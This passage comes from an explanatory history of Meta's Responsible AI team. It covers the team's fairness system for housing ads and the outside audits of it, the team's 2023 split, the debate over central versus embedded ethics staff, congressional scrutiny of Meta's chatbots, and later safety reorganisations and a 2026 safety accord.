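VRS also applies a different idea of fairness from the implied thresholds RAI published in 2021. Bakalar and colleagues had argued against forcing results to match across groups by default. VRS pushes the audience towards a match whatever caused the gap, even if one group is less interested in the ad. Meta justified this by the history of discrimination in American housing, which may have shaped what people look for and click on. A model could therefore predict their clicks accurately and still pass on the disadvantage. In the terms of the 2021 paper, this is a decision about what the product is for, and Meta made it in negotiations with the government.

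### RAI's share of the work

RAI's clearest contribution to VRS was measuring race. Meta's white paper calls solving this problem a "prerequisite" for the system. RAI also helped explain VRS to the public, since one of its policy managers has the byline on the blog post that introduced the system, Meta (2023).

The evidence for crediting RAI with the controller and the changes to the auction is much weaker. Timmaraju and colleagues thank the "Ads Fairness, Responsible AI, and Integrity teams" without saying what each did. The white paper attributes the wider work on ad fairness to several dozen people, including engineers, data scientists, lawyers and the Civil Rights team. Only Miranda Bogen co-wrote all three technical papers, which cover race measurement, VRS for a general audience, and the VRS algorithms. The algorithms paper credits seven engineers with equal contributions, and none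 of them co-wrote the race-measurement paper. VRS was therefore a company project to which RAI contributed an essential part.

### Targets and outside review

The settlement set targets for the share of housing ads that must stay within a given variance. The table shows the targets for ads with more than 1,000 impressions and Meta's results for May to August 2024, from Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024).

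| Variance limit | Target share of ads | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% or less | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5% or less | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, 10% or less | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, 5% or less | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta beat every target, but the targets for race are looser and allow nearly one ad in five to exceed the 10% limit.

Guidehouse is a consulting firm that Meta proposed and paid, with the Justice Department's consent. It recalculated the variance of every ad and got the same results as Meta. That rules out errors in the final arithmetic, but Guidehouse worked from totals that Meta supplied for each ad. It could not trace those totals to individual users, so it created a synthetic dataset to test how Meta samples audiences and estimates race.

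In that dataset, the results changed with the BISG cut-off. Guidehouse accepted a 50% cut-off because it is standard practice. It also found that the privacy noise could sometimes make Meta's results look better than they were. Meta left out some impressions, for example when it did not know a user's sex or when a ZIP code had too few residents for a reliable estimate. Guidehouse concluded that none of this affected Meta's compliance in the period it examined.

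### An independent test

Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, tested VRS from outside Meta by buying ads. They ran each ad twice, once falsely labelled as a housing ad, which switched VRS on, and once without the label. They used ads for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and financial services rather than housing, because Meta might have rejected housing ads without the label. Each ad ran for a day on a budget of $20. The audiences came from North Carolina voter records and had equal numbers of Black and white men and women. The researchers ran 36 pairs of ads, half to measure race and half to measure gender.

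VRS reduced the racial gap. The variance for race fell from above 10% in all 18 pairs without VRS to below 10% in every pair with it, including 15 pairs below 5%. There was less to correct for gender, since 15 of 18 ads had a variance below 5% without VRS.

The researchers could not see Meta's eligible ratios, so they estimated them from the average audience of the ads run with VRS. This is somewhat circular, because it assumes VRS works on average. But the estimates were close to the make-up of the accounts Meta had matched to the voter records, which makes the result more credible.

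Although VRS brought an improvement, the ads reached 9.8% fewer people on average with it on, and the cost per person reached rose by 12%. In four of six comparisons for the hair-product ad, both groups being compared saw less of it. Meta had written in 2023 that changing the multiplier does not necessarily change what advertisers pay, since the price also depends on competing ads. That may be true of a single auction, but in these tests the same money reached fewer people.

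By October 2023, Meta had voluntarily extended VRS to job and credit ads in the United States, as Austin (2023) announced in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts*. Imana and colleagues found that it had little effect on those ads. The audience for their hair-product ad was 60–65% Black without VRS, 55–60% Black with a job or credit label, and 43–44% Black with the housing label. They tested only one ad on three audiences, so this is weaker evidence than the housing result. Still, the settlement's targets did not cover job and credit ads, and Meta may have applied looser standards to them.

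The targets count impressions, so showing an ad once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would produce no variance. They also give small and large ads the same weight. Using a sample of political ads, Imana and colleagues calculated that if Meta let the largest 19% of ads miss the racial target, 79% of impressions would go uncorrected. They had no evidence that Meta does this, but the settlement would allow it.

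The researchers also tried a simpler method, dividing the $20 equally among four campaigns aimed at Black women, Black men, white women and white men. In most of the tests, this reached more people in every group than VRS did, at a lower cost per person. VRS could evidently be more efficient. But to split budgets this way, Meta would have to sort individual users by estimated race and target housing ads at them on that basis. It had designed VRS to avoid this, and doing so could raise legal problems of its own.

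### The end of the settlement

The agreement placed VRS under court oversight until 27 June 2026, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*. Its requirements applied only during that term, although the parties could ask the court to change it. It is unclear whether they did, or whether Meta has kept VRS running since.

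## The November 2023 split: reasons, reactions and what followed

On Saturday 18 November 2023, a few weeks after Meta had told the British government that it was still investing in RAI, the technology news site The Information reported, based on an internal post, that the company was breaking up the team. Most members would join the Generative AI group, formed that February, and the others would move to AI infrastructure. Meta confirmed the move by email the same day, according to Reuters' *Meta moves members of its Responsible AI team* (2023). OpenAI's board crisis dominated the technology headlines that weekend.

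The split moved people to other jobs inside Meta. Layoffs had come earlier in 2023, and by October the team was half its former size, according to The Daily Upside's *Meta Stamps Out its Responsible AI Team*, which cites Business Insider. Headlines that said Meta had "disbanded" the team were accurate, but readers could easily mistake them for news of job cuts.

### Stated and inferred reasons

Meta told Reuters it wanted to bring the staff closer to the development of core products and technologies. The Decoder's *Meta splits Responsible AI team between generative AI and AI infrastructure* quotes company spokesman Jon Carvill as saying the change would help Meta "better scale to meet our future needs". Carvill also promised that staff moving to generative AI would "continue to support relevant cross-Meta efforts on responsible AI development and use".

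Closeness to products was the most specific of these reasons. Meta had made much the same case when it broke up its central AI organisation in June 2022, but it put RAI in Social Impact, away from most AI engineers. The 2023 move fitted that argument better. Meta also seems to have attached fewer conditions to it. In 2022, Meta had told the product groups taking over AI systems to keep advancing the state of the art as well as supporting existing products. Meta's statement to Reuters included no such requirement for work on harms, and the word "relevant" left the company free to decide how much help other products would get.

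General assurances had not protected the team before. In March 2023 a Meta representative told Fortune (2023) that ethics was still a cornerstone of the company's AI research, but seven months later half of RAI was gone.

Outsiders suggested other motives. The first Reuters story said the split came as Meta was diverting more resources to generative AI. This was Reuters's description, not Meta's, but the circumstances support it. Meta had begun giving advertisers generative tools in October, and two days before the split it showed new systems for editing images and generating video. Most of RAI then moved to the group responsible for this work. This is consistent with Meta's explanation, since a company might well send its specialists in harm to its fastest-growing products. The two accounts differ on what the specialists would do there, which Meta has not published.

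TechTarget's *Possible reasons for Meta disbanding its responsible AI team* collected several more theories. Nikhil Lai, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, linked the decision to Zuckerberg's "year of efficiency", the cost-cutting drive in which Meta laid off more than 21,000 people. Michael Bennett, who led responsible AI work at Northeastern University, thought Meta might have wanted the team to contribute more to revenue.

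Cost-cutting explains the earlier layoffs better than it explains the split. Moving people between departments does not reduce what Meta spends on salaries, and the company had just reported its most profitable quarter in two years, which is why The Daily Upside called the decision "elective surgery". If efficiency meant having the remaining staff work on products, this explanation is hard to distinguish from the one about generative AI.

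Bennett also suggested that Meta was preparing for regulation. President Biden had issued an executive order on AI in October, and European governments were negotiating the EU's AI Act. Meta might have expected that within six to twelve months it would care more about obeying the law than about advice from its own ethicists. But RAI already worked largely on compliance, so the prospect of more laws would have been a reason to keep the team together. A source had told Business Insider that the team was now "trying to make sure we don't break any laws or get sued again". Bennett presented these explanations as possibilities, and Meta did not answer TechTarget's request for comment.

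### The safety work already under way in generative AI

The people who moved to generative AI joined a group that already had a safety process. Meta's *Building Generative AI Responsibly*, from September 2023, describes how the company prepared the chatbots and image tools it launched that month.

Staff first listed the risks of each use, such as privacy breaches, illegal content and deliberate misuse. They then trained the text models to avoid unsafe answers. People labelled sample answers as safe or unsafe under Meta's policies, and engineers used the labels to build a reward model, a second program that scores answers. The chatbot learned to give answers that scored well. Meta trained separate reward models for safety and helpfulness because a single one worked badly when the two goals conflicted, as when an accurate answer to a dangerous request is both helpful and unsafe.

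Engineers also gave the model written instructions that led it to give safer answers, then trained it further on those answers. This made it less likely to comply with unsafe requests.

Testers then spent thousands of hours red teaming, which means writing prompts meant to provoke bad behaviour. They covered risks such as criminal planning, human trafficking, sexually explicit content and unqualified medical advice. The testers included "specialized teams with expertise in responsible and safe AI", though Meta does not identify these teams as RAI. As a last safeguard, automated filters checked users' prompts and the chatbot's replies, and substituted a prepared response if either looked harmful.

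These checks mostly test whether an answer is acceptable, while RAI had specialised in fairness between groups. A chatbot could refuse every dangerous request and still give worse advice to people who write in a particular dialect. Former RAI members could therefore add expertise in fairness to the process.

An exchange with a US senator suggests that the process needed it. Edward Markey (2023) wrote to Zuckerberg on 27 September, urging Meta to hold back its chatbots until it understood how they would affect young users. He asked, among other things, whether and how Meta had tested the chatbots for discrimination by race, sex, sexual orientation and other characteristics.

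Kevin Martin, Meta's vice president for North America policy, answered on 25 October in Meta's letter to Markey (2023). He described the red teaming, training and filters, and wrote that Meta was "taking steps to help reduce potential bias". He identified no test in the letter that compared the chatbots' performance across groups. Markey had also asked about the voluntary AI safety commitments companies had made to the White House in July, which covered research on bias. Martin replied that they were aimed at more advanced future models, "as distinct from our recently released AI features".

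This was three and a half weeks before the split. Meta may have run tests that Martin didn't mention, but the answer somewhat supports moving fairness specialists into the Generative AI group. It also counts against the old arrangement, because a central team with five years' experience measuring bias had had little visible effect on the company's most prominent new product.

### Central or embedded

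Kashyap Kompella, chief executive of the analyst firm RPA2AI Research, told TechTarget there was "definitely some logic" in putting ethics staff near engineers, because each side could learn the other's goals, methods and constraints. For example, an engineer may not know that a dataset leaves out some users, and an ethicist may propose a test that would take months to run.

It also matters when safety staff join a project. At a US Senate hearing in September 2024, Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, asked whether a company brings in its safety staff when it first conceives a product, or gives them the product a couple of weeks before launch and tells them to do what they can (Hendrix, 2024, *Transcript*). Staff who work in the product group are more likely to be involved from the start. RAI had often come in late, with tests that product teams could decline and system cards that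 took long negotiations to release.

The usual objection is that embedded staff lose their independence, because someone who wants to delay a launch now reports to the managers responsible for it. William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, told the same hearing that OpenAI often promised customers a release date before deciding how much safety testing to do, and that office politics influenced the decision. Saunders was describing another company, but Meta competed in the same market and faced similar pressure.

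RAI had less independence to lose than the objection implies, because it could only advise. Margaret Mitchell, a former Google researcher who helped invent model cards, told the senators that responsible AI teams are useful to companies that want to say they have them, but are "usually left out of the room" when important decisions come up. She was speaking of the industry in general, but the description fits RAI, whose fairness tests were optional.

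Career advancement is a problem under either arrangement. David Evan Harris, who worked at Facebook and Meta from 2018 to 2023, first on the Civic Integrity team and then on RAI, recalled an acquaintance who avoided such teams because "you can never show impact". Success meant that something bad had not happened, which is hard to prove in a performance review. At Google, Mitchell responded by turning ethical work into things a company could launch, and model cards began that way. An embedded specialist may more easily share credit for a launch, but gets little reward for arguing that a product should be delayed.

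The case for a central team is strongest for problems that cross products. RAI worked on estimating race for housing ads and on encrypted surveys for Instagram. Both methods could serve other parts of the company, but a single product group has little reason to fund tools that mainly help other groups. The VRS kept running after the split because a court settlement required it. No such settlement covered Fairness Flow, and Meta did not name a new owner for it in the statement that Reuters quoted.

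Schroepfer had told Hao that a central team was "best practice" and that the company would still need one to keep up with the latest research. His conditions for creating a dedicated team were that a subject be important, fast-moving and poorly understood. Generative AI met all three in 2023, so by that reasoning it was an odd time to do without such a team. Meta could count the Generative AI group as that team, although the group's main job was to build products and Schroepfer had been defending a team whose main job was to examine them.

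Kompella advised clients to put ethics staff into product teams during development and to keep a separate governance layer for risk, legal and compliance oversight. This seems the most sensible position, because helping to design a product and deciding whether it is safe to release are different jobs, and the same person will struggle to do both well. Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* reports that Microsoft kept a central Office of Responsible AI when it laid off its ethics and society team in March 2023. Meta still had lawyers and a company-wide privacy review, but it announced no equivalent office when it split RAI.

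McKay conceded in *Meta Disbands Responsible AI Team* that the move might integrate responsible practices more directly into products, but doubted that this could replace a dedicated team's oversight. Alan Pelz-Sharpe of the research firm Deep Analysis was more pessimistic. He told TechTarget that "without strong policing of AI, the rush to profit will always win out", arguing that making these systems truly safe takes more time and money than a business can justify. If he is right, the choice between central and embedded teams matters much less than whether anyone outside the company can enforce a standard.

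### A former member's testimony

Harris drew a similar conclusion in *Written Testimony of David Evan Harris* (2024), prepared for the same Senate hearing. He named the two teams he had worked on and added, "Today, those teams do not exist." He used their disappearance to argue for binding regulation, his priority since leaving Meta.

Harris's main example was Facebook's 2018 decision to show fewer viral videos and more posts from friends and family. TikTok attracted the audience for viral videos, and Facebook and Instagram later promoted their own short videos to win it back. He concluded that when one company restrains itself, a less responsible competitor fills the gap. The example concerns what a company chooses to offer, so the same pressure would affect both a central team and embedded staff.

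Harris also told the senators that people in at least two of the biggest technology companies compared regulators to a bear that chases the companies and eats the slowest. On this view, a company only has to show that a competitor is doing worse. If executives at Meta thought this way, cuts to ethics teams elsewhere in 2023 would have made it easier to break up RAI, but Harris did not claim that they did.

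Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, asked whether safety teams had shrunk at every company. Harris described large layoffs across the industry and a retreat from policies meant to protect elections. He said TikTok was the one exception he had seen, and that it had hired many of the people other companies let go. Blumenthal replied that a company's investment in such teams was the measure of its commitment to safeguards, and that the companies had been "backsliding".

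Headcount is a reasonable measure of the 2023 layoffs but is less useful for judging the split, because RAI's remaining members still worked at Meta afterwards. Harris was right that the team no longer existed, but his testimony does not cover what its former members did next.

### Chatbots and children

The most serious later test of Meta's promise came in August 2025, when Reuters reported that the company had permitted its chatbots to hold "sensual" conversations with children. A bipartisan group of senators, including Brian Schatz, Josh Hawley and Katie Britt, then wrote to Zuckerberg (Chalfant, 2025, *Senators press Meta on AI chatbots*). Reuters had also described Zuckerberg's frustration with the slow pace of the company's AI rollout, and the senators connected the two, writing that children's wellbeing "should not be sacrificed in the race for AI development", according to Schatz's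 office.

The word "permitted" matters because the tests Meta described in 2023 checked whether a model broke the company's policies. If a policy allows a harmful conversation, a chatbot can have it and still pass the tests. RAI's own 2021 framework had treated a bad rule as a separate policy problem that better models cannot fix. Someone with the authority to question the rule would have had to catch the problem.

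Meta had also had an early warning in 2023, when Markey asked whether it had studied the social and emotional effects of chatbots on young users and requested copies of any research. Martin's answer listed notifications for parents, a guide for teenagers, a minimum age of 13 and regular consultation with outside advisers on youth and safety, but no study of the chatbots' effects. Two years later the senators asked Meta to spend more on research into how chatbots affect children's development, refer users to mental health services and stop targeting ads at minors.

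By 2025 Meta's checks, wherever they sat in the company, had not stopped a policy that most people would have recognised as dangerous to children. But none of this shows that the split caused the failure. The chatbots launched while RAI still existed, and neither the senators nor Chalfant's report mentioned the team. Even at full strength, RAI could only have advised against the rule.

### Safety staff since 2025

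In May 2025 Meta reorganised its AI staff again to speed up new products. Axios' *Meta shuffles AI team to compete with OpenAI and Google* describes a memo in which Chris Cox, the chief product officer, divided one large organisation in two. An AI products team took over the Meta AI assistant and the AI features in Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, while a unit called AGI Foundations took over the underlying models, including Llama.

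Cox wanted to give each organisation more ownership while "minimizing (but making explicit) team dependencies". That helps teams work quickly, but a safety review by another team is a dependency. The split also meant that safety work had to span both organisations, because a chatbot's behaviour depends on both the model and the product built around it. The Axios report does not mention a unit responsible for safety across the two.

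In 2026 Meta paid more public attention to responsible AI. It published *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* in April, and The Information's *Inside Meta’s Efforts to Ensure Its Upcoming ‘Hatch’ AI Agent Won’t Go Rogue* describes an extensive effort to make the agent safe before release. An agent acts on a user's behalf, so its mistakes can do more direct damage than a chatbot's bad answer.

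At the end of June, Meta also hired staff from Virtue AI, a safety start-up that had worked with OpenAI and Anthropic. They included three of its co-founders, Bo Li, Sanmi Koyejo and Dawn Song. Song, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, became Meta's vice president of AI research, according to *New Meta AI research chief says the next frontier is AI agents* (Hale, 2026). A senior research post might have given a safety specialist more influence than RAI ever had.

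The arrangement lasted about three months. On 2 October, the news site Semafor reported that Meta had dismissed employees it hired from Virtue AI, according to the South Korean outlet iNews24 (Jeon, 2026). Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, said the arrangement had not gone as planned and blamed a clash of working styles. There is no public evidence that the dispute was about safety. Stone added that Meta Superintelligence Labs, the company's advanced AI division, was still working on safety, risk management and alignment (making AI systems act in line with human values and intentions).

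Stone's answer indicates that Meta still places this work inside the organisation that develops its AI, as it did in November 2023. It is not publicly known how many people do the work or whether any of them came from RAI.

### A new internal team

On 29 September 2026 Meta, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord on AI safety with President Trump. The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed on the first ones. The Jerusalem Post also covered the meeting in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

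The companies have until 31 December to set up internal teams and bring in outside auditors to monitor the safety of their models (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). Further deadlines in January cover standards for internal controls and reviews by company boards (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

Three years after breaking up RAI, Meta has thus agreed to have a dedicated safety team, though it may not resemble the old one. Monitoring the safety of models need not include measuring fairness between groups, and Meta might be able to meet the requirement with people who already work at Superintelligence Labs.

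The auditors and board reviews would be a bigger change, because RAI had no formal outside check on its work except the housing settlement, which a court could enforce. The accord is nonbinding, as Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) notes, and a company that misses a deadline faces no penalty.
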